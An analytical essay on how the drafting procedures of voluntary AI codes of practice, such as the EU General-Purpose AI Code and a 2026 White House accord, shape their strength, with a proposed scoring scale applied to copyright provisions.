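# How drafting procedures shape the strength of voluntary AI codes of practice

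## What a voluntary code of practice is and how one is drafted

A voluntary code of practice is a written set of commitments that companies may choose to sign. The companies usually sell the same kind of product or trade in the same market, and the commitments address a harm their business can cause, such as unsafe AI models, false information on social media or the advertising of sugary food to children. Governments, central banks and trade associations tend to start such codes where no law exists yet, or where the law does not specify what companies must do in practice.

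Two codes for AI companies show how much the results of drafting can differ. The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU AI Code) on 10 July 2025, after a year of drafting with more than 1,400 participants. It has three chapters and is based on a statute, the EU AI Act. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026, is one page long, plus a page of signatures. It creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

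The strength of a code means how much its text requires, how precisely it states those requirements, what checks it provides for and what follows from a breach. Strength is separate from coverage, which is the share of the relevant companies or market that has signed the code or a given part of it. Every large company can sign a weak code, perhaps because it is weak. Strength is also separate from whether signatories keep their promises.

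### Laws, standards and company policies

A voluntary code of practice binds only those who sign it, whereas a law binds everyone in its scope, including companies that objected to it. The consequences of breaching a code depend on its text and on any related law, and sometimes the only consequence is bad press. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the White House accord "morally binding", which implies that no court will enforce it.

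A technical standard is a specification against which an engineer or auditor can test a product or process. Standards organisations write them, often over several years. In the EU, a company that follows a "harmonised" standard, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is presumed to meet the law. A code is quicker to produce and can cover conduct that nobody yet knows how to measure well, but it may be temporary. Under the AI Act, companies may rely on a code only until a harmonised standard appears, and *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis published by ai-regulation.com in early 2025, warned that formal standards could eventually replace the code entirely.

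A single company's policy is the easiest of these documents to write and the easiest to undo, because the company can amend it alone. Several AI developers have such policies on dangerous capabilities. A code is a shared text that no signatory can change alone, though any signatory can leave. A code can also require company policies. Under the safety chapter of the EU AI Code, each signatory has to write its own safety framework and show it to the regulator (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

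### Co-regulation and the legal function of the EU AI Code

Self-regulation means that an industry writes and enforces its own rules. In co-regulation, a law sets the duty and a code, written with industry, sets out how to meet it. European policymakers were slow to adopt co-regulation. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* describes an early period in which they thought codes too weak for continental legal traditions, while Britain had used them for much longer. A code on illegal hate speech followed in 2016 and one on disinformation in 2018. Critics faulted the disinformation code for its lack of enforcement. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, then gave codes a formal place in regulation. The closest precedent for AI is probably the EU's data protection law, under which a company can point to an approved code of conduct as evidence that it complies.

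The AI Act follows this pattern. It addresses providers, the companies that develop general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks) and place them on the market. Article 53 obliges all providers to document their models and to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Article 55 adds duties for the few providers whose models carry systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. These duties are broad. For example, the Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not specify how many tests to run or who should run them.

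Article 56 requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to encourage and facilitate the drafting of a code. The AI Office and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, must ensure that the code covers at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission and the Board then judge whether the finished code is adequate. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they have confirmed that it is, so a signatory can show that it complies with the Act by adhering to the code. A provider that does not sign has the same duties but must show compliance by other means.

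Signing brings a provider some practical advantages. In its published answers to questions about the code, the European Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and says that enforcement will focus on whether they keep to the code. The AI Office undertook to treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith during the first year after the duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, and it may take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount.

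A company might decide against signing because it expects regulators to look first at providers that broke specific promises, and to find it harder to pursue one that made none. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* raises this possibility, but also the opposite one, that non-signatories may attract closer scrutiny because they have to justify their own methods. Which is right depends on how the AI Office uses its staff, which the Act does not settle.

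The Act also allows the Commission to give a code "general validity" but does not define the phrase. On a broad reading, the code would bind every provider, much as a wage agreement binds a whole sector when the German state extends it. On a narrower reading, closer to data protection law, the code would be recognised across the EU but would not bind non-signatories. The Commission had taken no position when the analysis appeared. The broad reading would give even a company that never intends to sign a reason to contest the code's wording.

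Companies have weaker reasons to sign a code that isn't backed by statute. A company can point to its promise when legislators ask for more, and it gains some assurance that its rivals will bear similar costs. Basu wrote that the White House accord made industry self-regulation Washington's official response to a run of AI safety failures and referred vaguely to future "laws or regulations". It is hard to say how much the prospect of such laws influenced the companies. Trump was telling them at the time to police themselves, so the threat from the White House, at least, was faint.

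### The steps of drafting

Most drafting processes follow the same steps: a mandate, the choice of participants, the choice of drafters, a first draft, one or more rounds of consultation, a final text, signature, and review. Small codes skip or combine some of these steps. Decisions at each step can make the text stronger or weaker.

The convener, the body that starts the process and sets its rules, issues the mandate. The most important part of the mandate is its scope, which can set a minimum the code must cover and a limit it must not exceed. The EU AI Code had to cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, and the European Commission is firm that it neither creates new obligations nor extends existing ones. That limit is less definite than it sounds because the duties are so general. During the drafting, civil society groups wanted mandatory external evaluation, in which qualified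 people independent of a model's provider test the model. Companies replied that the code should not go beyond the Act, so both sides were in effect arguing about what the Act already required. A mandate can also name a legal backstop, which is a binding rule or penalty that applies, or is threatened, if no adequate code emerges.

Next the convener chooses the participants. It can open the process to anyone with an interest or invite a few companies, and it can give everyone the same access or let some groups attend meetings that others only read about. The EU process included industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and member states. The participants in the White House accord were roughly the people who attended a lunch. People who would bear a product's risks can press for a stricter text only if they join the process early enough to influence it.

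The drafter is the person or group that writes the text and decides which comments enter it. The convener mainly chooses between the companies themselves and people who do not work for them. The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of working groups, each of which discussed one part of the code. In the case of the accord, one of the companies it was meant to restrain reportedly drafted the text. Gold first reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026) that the idea came out of a conversation between Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the Speaker of the House at a state dinner the week before the signing. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, gathered support for it. These accounts depend on unnamed sources, though two newsrooms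 obtained them separately.

The first draft is the starting point for negotiation. Drafters can begin with demanding, specific measures and expect to lose some of them, or begin with general language and add detail later. Starting with general language draws less opposition at first, but it means the strictest details come late, when their supporters have less time to defend them and companies are already tired of the process.

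A consultation round is one cycle of publishing a draft, collecting comments and revising the text. The EU AI Code went through three rounds, with more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The first draft appeared in November 2024 and the second on 19 December. The third was due in the week of 17 February 2025 but came out about three weeks late, on 11 March, because the chairs wanted to work in the comments and make the text legally robust. These figures measure how much the drafters had to read, but not whose comments changed the text. That depends on how the drafters weigh comments from companies that may refuse to sign against comments from groups that cannot sign, and probably also on whether they have to explain rejections publicly.

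Finally, someone must have the authority to end the drafting. There must also be a sign-off threshold, which sets how many of the companies addressed, or which of them, must accept a text before it counts as agreed or worth having. If every company has to agree, the most reluctant one can determine how strict the code is. Under the EU procedure, the experts finished the text and public authorities judged it, so no provider had a formal veto, but the drafters knew that providers could still decline to sign.

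The terms of signature can change what a company takes on. The main choice is whether to let companies sign only part of a code. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* had argued for separate codes on intellectual property, transparency and risk, partly so that agreement on the easier subjects would not have to wait for the harder ones. The final code stayed a single document, but its chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security were written separately, and a provider could sign one without the others. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. If providers had been required to sign the whole code or none of it, xAI might have accepted the other two chapters or signed nothing, and we can't tell which from one case.

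The last step is to decide who may reopen the text, how often and on what grounds, because a text about AI goes out of date quickly. The AI Office will review the EU AI Code at least every two years. Review can tighten a code, but it also gives companies another chance to remove what they disliked. The White House accord had no timetable when the companies signed it, but in December 2026 they agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, lists internal safety teams and arrangements for outside evaluation by 31 December, and internal controls and independent review committees by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies are to hire outside auditors by the earlier date. A text with little detail can therefore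 be made more precise after companies sign it, although nobody has said what happens to a company that misses a deadline.

### The cases and the question

The cases below come from AI, online platforms, advertising and finance. The two AI pledges from autumn 2026 have separate rows because their drafting procedures had little in common.

| Case | Sector | Year | Convener | Drafter | Signatories |
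|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Code | AI | 2025 | European Commission (AI Office) | Thirteen independent experts | 28 companies, plus xAI for one chapter (April 2026) |
| White House accord | AI | 2026 | White House | Mark Zuckerberg, with help from Jensen Huang and officials, by press accounts | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Dumfries House Principles | AI | 2026 | King Charles III | Ditchley Foundation, after confidential talks | Unclear |
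| EU disinformation code | Online platforms | 2018, revised 2022 | European Commission | Platforms and advertising bodies; a wider group in 2022 | Platforms, advertising bodies; later also fact-checkers and civil society groups |
| Codes on food advertising to children | Advertising | From 2006 | Mostly trade and self-regulatory bodies | Mostly the companies and these bodies | Large food and drink makers |
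| FX Global Code | Currency trading | 2017 | Central banks | Central bankers and market participants | Banks, investors, trading platforms and others |

The Dumfries House Principles are marked "unclear" because sources differ on whether companies signed them. King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British body that hosts private policy discussions, ran the talks that followed. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories of the ten principles, which were published on 4 December. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists most of the same companies only as participants in the work, and states that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. Uncertainty about who signed makes it difficult to hold any company to the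 principles.

Anyone designing such a process needs to know whether the procedure itself changes the result, or whether the interests and legal threats behind it decide the result. One view is that companies accept only what they would have accepted anyway, and that even independent drafters learn where that limit lies during the consultation and write up to it. On this view, a different set of chairs would have produced much the same EU AI Code, and the White House accord is thin more because there was no statute than because Zuckerberg wrote it. The rival view is that companies often have no fixed limit. They may tolerate a strict measure that is already in the draft, even if they would never have proposed it, in which case the choice of who writes the first draft itself affects the result.

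Comparing the EU AI Code with the accord cannot show which of these views is right, because the two differ in both procedure and legal backing. The lists of signatories don't help much either. Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU AI Code and attended the White House lunch but did not sign the accord. Meta, whose chief executive reportedly wrote the accord, was not on the Commission's list of the Code's signatories in April 2026. These differences could reflect the content of the texts, the laws behind them or the politics at the time.

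Comparisons provide better evidence when either the drafting procedure or the law stays roughly constant. Successive drafts of the EU AI Code had the same statute behind them, so if a safety provision shrank between two drafts, the law alone does not explain it, although political pressure on the drafters may have changed. The FX Global Code had an elaborate drafting process and imposes no legal obligations, so it helps test whether only a statute produces a demanding text. The disinformation code is harder to interpret because the Commission changed the procedure between 2018 and 2022 while the Digital Services Act was pending, and either could have improved the text.

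## How to measure the strength of a code

Whether a provision became weaker between two drafts often depends on a few words, and people with a stake in the result read those words differently. Two readers who separately apply a useful measure to the same text should therefore get nearly the same score.

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) offers a good starting point by separating three dimensions on which international agreements differ. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires or forbids. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts or agencies, have to interpret and apply the rule. An agreement can be high on one dimension and low on another. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and precise but gives almost no authority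 to third parties, while the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is moderately precise but explicitly non-binding.

The dimensions need some adjustment for voluntary codes. Nearly all such codes are low on obligation in the strict legal sense, so it is more useful to score how firmly the wording commits a signatory. Abbott and colleagues also deliberately leave out how demanding a rule is. They point out that a "drive slowly" sign could slow traffic more than a 55 mph limit if drivers on that road usually do 50. A code can likewise become more precise but less demanding, so a scorer has to record changes in scope separately.

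### Six questions about each provision

The scale below has two yes-or-no questions for each dimension: V and U for obligation, T and D for precision, and O and C for delegation. Each yes earns one point, so a provision scores from 0 to 6.

| Letter | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | Is the verb binding? | "will", "must", "commit to" | "should", "may", "are encouraged to" |
| U | Is the duty unqualified? | No softening words | "reasonable efforts", "best efforts", "appropriate", "proportionate" |
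| T | Is there a measurable target? | A named standard, list, number or document | A general aim, or only a record of what the company did |
| D | Is there a deadline? | A date, a number of days or a named moment | "Regularly", "within a reasonable time", or nothing |
| O | Can outsiders check? | Publication, a complaints procedure, an independent test | Records that stay inside the company |
| C | Does a breach have a consequence? | A penalty in the code or in a law behind it | Bad press only |

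The question about the verb does not depend on who issued the text. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) instead counts "should" as enforceable if the issuing body has enforcement powers. Most of the 94 "must" requirements in that study's sample were outside hard law, so a firm verb is weak evidence of legal force. On the six-question scale, enforcement powers belong under C, and considering them under V as well would count them twice.

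Companies tend to use qualifiers where a firm promise would burden them most. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as significant as pausing development. The scale gives "best efforts" and "reasonable efforts" the same grade, although a contract lawyer might distinguish between them. Finer grades would capture that difference but would also give scorers more to disagree about.

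Scorers also need shared rules. They first list every duty that appears in any draft, so that a deleted duty scores 0 instead of dropping out of the comparison. Where a provision has several sentences, they score the one that states the main duty. A provision that only encourages or permits something scores 0 on every question, because nobody can breach it. For each point they award, they quote the words that justify it. Two people score the text separately and publish how often they agreed before they discussed their differences.

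### Text, coverage and compliance

These scores describe only the text. Suppose ten companies develop a certain kind of model, and a convener is considering two versions of a clause on external evaluation, neither of them backed by law.

| | Strict version | Loose version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Signatories will publish an independent test report before release | Signatories may consider independent testing |
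| Text score | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Coverage | 4 of 10 companies | 10 of 10 companies |
| Compliance | 3 of 4 signatories | 10 of 10 signatories |

The loose version does better on coverage and compliance, but it might not lead to any tests. The strict version produces three published reports, which may still be a poor result if the six companies that refused to sign have the most dangerous models.

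*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments they signed in 2023 and 2024, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%. The eight that joined that September averaged about 45%, and Apple, which signed in 2024, scored 13%. The later signatures more than doubled the number of companies covered and lowered the average score to 53%.

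Even these compliance figures depend partly on what companies disclose and which models they make. A company that did the work but published nothing scored zero. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-made audio and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either.

Coverage can vary within a single code. For example, xAI signed only one chapter of the EU AI Code. Coverage can also shrink after companies sign, as when online platforms dropped commitments under the EU disinformation code in 2025.

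### Why counting commitments misleads

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) had 21 commitments. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 18, two for all providers and 16 for providers of models with systemic risk. The final text has 12. By this count, the code shrank by more than two fifths in seven months.

Much of the drop from sixteen safety commitments to ten came from merging. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), a law firm's guide to the final text, describes the change as consolidation, with some technical content moving to annexes. For example, the third draft had separate commitments on documentation and on public transparency, which the final text combines. A commitment can also lose content without changing the count, as the security commitment did when it lost its fixed minimum level of protection.

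Counting commitments does not help for copyright, because each version has exactly one copyright commitment. The measures under it, which are the detailed steps a signatory promises to take, went from eleven to six to five. The chairs who wrote the copyright section explained in the third draft where each of the eleven earlier measures had gone, and all had a successor. But one of these mergers weakened a measure. The second draft had a separate measure committing signatories to publish a summary of their copyright policy, and the third draft only encouraged them to do so. The later drop from six measures to five was a deletion.

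### Scoring the copyright provisions of the EU AI Code

EU law lets companies copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, if they have lawful access and the rightsholder has not opted out. The AI Act requires providers to have a copyright policy that covers these opt-outs. Much of the code's text on copyright concerns web crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training data. Websites can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to avoid.

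The table applies the six questions to eleven duties, and the letters show which points each version earned. Every binding provision gets the C point because the AI Act and its fines back all three versions. One scorer assigned all the scores, so there is no agreement rate between scorers to report.

| Duty | Second draft | Third draft | Final text | Change in scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a written copyright policy | 4 (VUTC) | 4 (VUTC) | 4 (VUTC) | Little |
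| Publish a summary of it | 5 (VUTOC) | 0 | 0 | Only encouraged from the third draft on |
| Check third-party datasets | 4 (VUDC) | 3 (VTC) | 0 | Much narrower, then deleted |
| Respect paywalls and other access limits | 2 (VC) | 4 (VUTC) | 4 (VUTC) | Narrower in third draft |
| Keep crawlers off pirate sites | 2 (VC) | 3 (VTC) | 5 (VUTDC) | Narrower in third draft |
| Follow robots.txt | 4 (VUTC) | 4 (VUTC) | 4 (VUTC) | Little |
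| Honour other machine-readable opt-outs | 2 (VC) | 2 (VC) | 4 (VUTC) | Little |
| Inform rightsholders about crawlers | 5 (VUTOC) | 3 (VOC) | 4 (VTOC) | Little |
| Prevent infringing output | 2 (VC) | 2 (VC) | 2 (VC) | Narrower, then wider |
| Ban infringing use in the terms of use | 4 (VUTC) | 4 (VUTC) | 4 (VUTC) | Open-source models exempt from third draft on; final text requires a notice |
| Offer a contact point and take complaints | 5 (VUTOC) | 5 (VUTOC) | 5 (VUTOC) | Fewer grounds for complaint, but small firms included |
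| **Total (of 66)** | **39** | **34** | **36** | |

The total barely moves, but individual duties changed a great deal and in both directions.

The commitment that weakened most covers datasets that a provider gets from someone else. In the second draft, signatories committed to copyright due diligence when they acquired such a dataset under an agreement. In the third draft, they only had to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information. The second draft already used "reasonable and proportionate efforts" for the detailed steps, such as getting assurances from the supplier and testing whether they were plausible, so the change in wording is smaller than it looks.

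Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* pointed out that the subject of the inquiry changed more. The second draft required a provider to ask about the copyright status of the data and whether the supplier had lawful access to it. The third required it to ask only whether the crawlers that gathered the data had obeyed robots.txt. The duty loses one point on the scale, which is plainly too little, and only the scope column shows how much narrower it became.

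The final text has no such measure. According to COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice*, the chair had told participants that the drafters might drop it because all categories of stakeholders had criticised it. COMMUNIA campaigns on copyright from users' point of view and took part in the consultation. If its account is right, the deletion was not simply a concession to providers. The final text makes explicit that copyright law still applies to data scraped by third parties, but signatories no longer promise to look into it.

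The third draft had a poor reputation among people who wanted a strict text, and COMMUNIA's *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025) found the draft's ambitions considerably toned down. However, some of the wording on crawling became firmer. The second draft required "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure lawful access to works, whereas the third banned outright getting around paywalls and similar barriers. The ban is easier to verify, though it covers less.

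The provision on pirate sites changed in the same way. The second draft referred to "widely known" sites, and the third to sites that courts or public authorities in Europe recognise as pirate sites. Rättighetsalliansen's *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, a comment from a Swedish rightsholders' group, objected that AI companies could scrape every pirate site that no court or authority had yet named. The code could not make such scraping lawful, but a signatory could do it without breaching this measure.

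In the third draft's copyright section, five of the duties in the table had a qualifier. Two of them lost it in the final text: the duty to honour opt-outs other than robots.txt and the duty to avoid pirate sites. In two more, the drafters exchanged one qualifier for another. "Reasonable efforts" against infringing output became "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards", and "reasonable measures" to inform rightsholders became "appropriate measures". The drafters deleted the fifth duty, on third-party datasets. Freshfields reports that unqualified commitments replaced "best efforts" language throughout the copyright chapter, but the phrase appeared only once in the third draft's copyright section, in the duty to honour other opt-outs. The Freshfields guide does not mention the deletion of the duty on third-party datasets.

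The change on opt-outs was still a substantial gain. According to COMMUNIA, the chair had long insisted on a full commitment only for robots.txt, the only international standard then available, while COMMUNIA and the rightsholders wanted it to extend to any standard that might emerge later. The law at least partly supported their position. Slaughter and May had noted that the duty to respect opt-outs under EU law is absolute, so a company could make its best efforts, comply with the code and still infringe copyright.

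Whether the final text is stronger than the second draft depends largely on how much weight a reader gives the dataset measure. Without that measure, the final text would score 36, the second draft 35 and the third draft 31.

The three versions contain almost no deadlines. The final text requires signatories to act on rightsholders' complaints "within a reasonable time". The third draft lacked this duty, and the table omits it because it is not the main duty in its provision. The drafters were more exact in the transparency chapter, which gives providers 14 days to answer certain requests from companies that build on their models.

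### Limits of the scores

Some scores depend on rules that another scorer might reasonably reject. The second draft attached key performance indicators to each copyright measure, and the chairs removed them from the third. Many of these indicators required only that a company document what it had done, and the scale gives no T point for documentation. If it gave one, the second draft would gain five points and reach 44, the later versions would gain none, and the result would be a clear weakening instead of a small one.

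Wording can also support two readings. The final text commits signatories to inform rightsholders about their crawlers "by making public such information", so the provision keeps its O point and regains the T point, but COMMUNIA concluded that the text had dropped all commitments to public disclosure. Similarly, a scorer who thought that the efforts language in the second draft governed the whole dataset measure would give it 3 points, and the measure's score would no longer fall between the second and third drafts.

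Two careful scorers of the White House commitments, using yes-or-no indicators, initially agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a main source of the disagreements. If each scorer answered yes about half the time, they would agree on half the scores by chance, so they achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A difference of two or three points out of 66 between drafts is well within the disagreement between scorers.

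Totals also treat all provisions as equally important. The duty to follow robots.txt and the duty to ban infringing use in the terms of use both score 4, but the first limits what a company can train on, while the second adds a line to a contract. The six questions also count equally, whereas Abbott and colleagues gave obligation the most weight and precision the least. They also warned against reading their own ranking strictly. The scale is therefore more reliable for comparing versions of one provision than for ranking different codes.

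The effect of a vague word also depends on who interprets it. Abbott and colleagues observe that an imprecise rule gives more authority to whoever can interpret it. Under the EU AI Code, the AI Office can judge for itself which safeguards are "appropriate". Under the White House accord of 2026, the companies mostly interpret the terms themselves. Both codes lose one point for the same qualifier, although it weakens the accord more.

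It is better to compare whole codes against a fixed list of what a good code would contain. Stelling and colleagues scored policies against 65 criteria, taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy that omitted a subject got no points for it, and the median policy scored 18%. The drawback is that the result depends on whether those industries are a fair standard for AI companies.

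Finally, a provision can score well even if it is impossible to carry out. The second draft required best efforts to prevent "overfitting", which happens when a model fits its training data so closely that it may reproduce parts of them. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that large providers called the term too vague and said that models need some overfitting to perform well. The third draft referred to memorisation instead, but the chair later reconsidered that term because it has no legal definition. If the drafters had written that signatories "will prevent overfitting", the score would have risen from 2 to 3, but if the providers were right, none of them could have complied without making its models worse. Scorers can partly guard against this by checking whether any company already does what a demanding provision requires. If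 none does, they also need an engineer's opinion on whether it is feasible.

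## Choosing the convener, the kind of process and the legal backstop

Whoever starts a code has to decide early what kind of process to run and what will happen if it fails. The convener's position limits both choices. A government can threaten to legislate and a trade association can expel members, but a king who convenes technology executives has neither power.

In direct negotiation, a government or other host agrees a text with a small number of companies. This is usually the fastest method, and it gets the attention of chief executives, who can commit their companies immediately. It also suits a host that lacks the power or the votes to pass a law. But people outside the negotiation can't point out what is missing, and a text that executives have to accept within days or weeks tends to be short and general.

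Companies can also write the code themselves, alone or through an association. They know their products and what each safeguard would cost, and they can update the text without waiting for a government. An association can make the code a condition of membership. But the companies then decide how much to ask of themselves, and competitors who agree on restraints must comply with competition law. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter to the bodies that write climate standards for companies, warns that undue influence by vested interests threatens the credibility of such standards.

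Open drafting, the method used for the EU AI Code, lets people outside the industry propose measures that companies would not have suggested and find loopholes in the ones they did. If the convener publishes the drafts, everyone can also see what was removed from one draft to the next. Open drafting is slow, and it needs something to keep companies involved because it will produce demands they dislike.

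Real processes often mix these methods. The White House accord of September 2026 looks like direct negotiation, but its first draft reportedly came from Meta's chief executive.

### Why companies accept more when the alternative is worse

A legal backstop gives companies a reason to agree to things they would otherwise refuse. Political scientists call this the "shadow of hierarchy", meaning that companies regulate themselves knowing that the state could step in. Héritier and Eckert, in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (2008), studied environmental self-regulation in the European plastics and paper industries. In 2000, for example, PVC makers promised to recycle more of the plastic and phase out some additives while the European Commission was considering legislation. Héritier and Eckert concluded that the threat of legislation was an important reason for industry to act.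 Because both industries adopted voluntary agreements, the study is better evidence of why agreements come about than of how often threats fail.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett turned a similar argument into a mathematical model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In the model, companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. People who want a stricter rule then decide whether to organise and lobby for one, which takes time and money. If they do, the government sets a rule that reflects the pressure from both sides. Companies can therefore prevent a law by cutting just enough pollution that campaigning for one is no longer worth the time and money.

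Suppose that a law would be worth 10 to campaigners and that campaigning for it would cost them 4. If companies voluntarily provide part of the benefit, x, campaigners gain only 10 − x from the law. They will not campaign once that gain falls to 4, so companies have to offer 6 to prevent a campaign. If campaigning costs 8, an offer of 2 is enough. An offer of 2 is also enough if campaigning costs 4 but campaigners expect to win only half the time, because their expected gain is then (10 − x)/2.

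If this is right, the strength of a voluntary measure depends mostly on how easily its critics could get a law, and only indirectly on how dangerous the product is. The measure is always weaker than the law it prevents. Campaigners can still benefit because they avoid a political fight, and Maxwell and colleagues identify conditions under which both sides end up better off. They also found that toxic emissions in the United States fell faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which they used as a measure of the threat of regulation. But membership could also reflect other pressures, such as customers who care about pollution.

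The model fits AI pledges poorly in one respect. In the model, companies cut pollution first, and campaigners see the cuts before deciding whether to lobby. A company that signs a pledge only promises to act later. If the promise alone satisfies legislators, the company gets its reward before acting and has less reason to follow through. A convener can partly correct for this by keeping the threat of legislation in place until companies have done what they promised, for instance by setting a date for legislators to review progress.

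### What happened in a code without sanctions

The US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is an example of a code with little enforcement. The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to commit to environmental and safety practices, but in the programme's first decade the association did not require outside audits and had no working system of penalties.

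*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using data on about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies. A federal law required plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners had joined. King and Lenox weighted the emissions by toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release. They then measured how far each company was above or below that level and how this changed over time.

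Companies that were dirtier than others in their sector were more likely to join. After joining, they did not improve faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied a longer period and corrected for the kinds of companies that join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants.

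A likely explanation is that a company with a bad record gains most from a respectable label, and without checks it can have one without doing the work. Lenox and Nash found support for this in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), which compared four trade association programmes. The forestry programme, whose association did expel members, did not attract the worst polluters. The sample is small, though, and the programmes differed in more than their penalties.

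This doesn't prove that AI pledges fail in the same way. The public barely noticed the conduct of hundreds of smaller chemical companies, while the press watches each of the leading AI companies closely. But researchers could measure Responsible Care against emissions that every plant had to report, whereas people who evaluate AI pledges depend much more on what companies choose to publish.

### The backstop in the AI Act

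The AI Act contains a backstop for the drafting process, separate from its fines. Under Article 56, the code was due by 2 May 2025. If it could not be finished by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could set common rules for the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It would have used an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation on which a committee of member states votes. The code came out on 10 July, after the May deadline but before the August one, so the Commission never had to decide whether to use this power.

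Common rules would have been worse for most companies than a code, because they would have bound every provider. Meta could not have opted out, as it did with the code, and xAI could not have accepted only one chapter. Companies would probably also have had less influence over the wording.

But the threat had weaknesses. The Act allowed the Commission to set common rules but didn't require it to, and officials would have needed time to write them and enough votes from member states. The general duties would have applied from 2 August in any case, without detailed guidance. That might have worried a company unsure what the Act required but suited one confident in its own interpretation. The deadline also put pressure on the Commission, which would have had to do the work itself if the process collapsed. Companies could use that pressure to get concessions.

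The situation also differs from the one Maxwell and colleagues describe, because the law already existed and signing could not prevent it. The legal backstop could push companies to accept a reasonable reading of their duties but gave them little reason to accept anything more.

### The White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024

Governments began to collect safety pledges from AI companies in 2023. Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four of them on 4 May, and on 21 July seven companies announced eight commitments negotiated with the White House. They promised, among other things, to have outside experts test their models, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to develop ways of marking AI-made content. Commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than the best then available. The companies intended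 the pledge to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

Companies kept some of these promises much better than others. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the highest total score, 83%. On the security of model weights, the average score was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The pledge gave outsiders no way to find out whether the companies' security was better than their scores indicated.

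The Seoul commitments of May 2024, which the British and South Korean governments announced with sixteen companies, were more specific in one respect. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, in February 2025. The framework had to name thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and the company committed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. An outsider can check whether a company published a framework on time and what the thresholds are. Twelve companies had produced frameworks by the time Stelling and colleagues scored them. The pledge did much less to make the frameworks demanding, because each company chose its own thresholds.

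### The three pledges of autumn 2026

The White House accord, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", consists mainly of four layers of controls. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes them at length. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as help with biological or chemical weapons, and to ensure that the models do not break into computer systems. An internal team must check that these controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator must also assess them. A committee of independent directors receives the reports.

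The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so a company with undemanding controls could pass. The reports go to the company's own board, so outsiders may learn that it has an auditor but not what the auditor found. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that companies were already taking some of these measures or had previously promised to.

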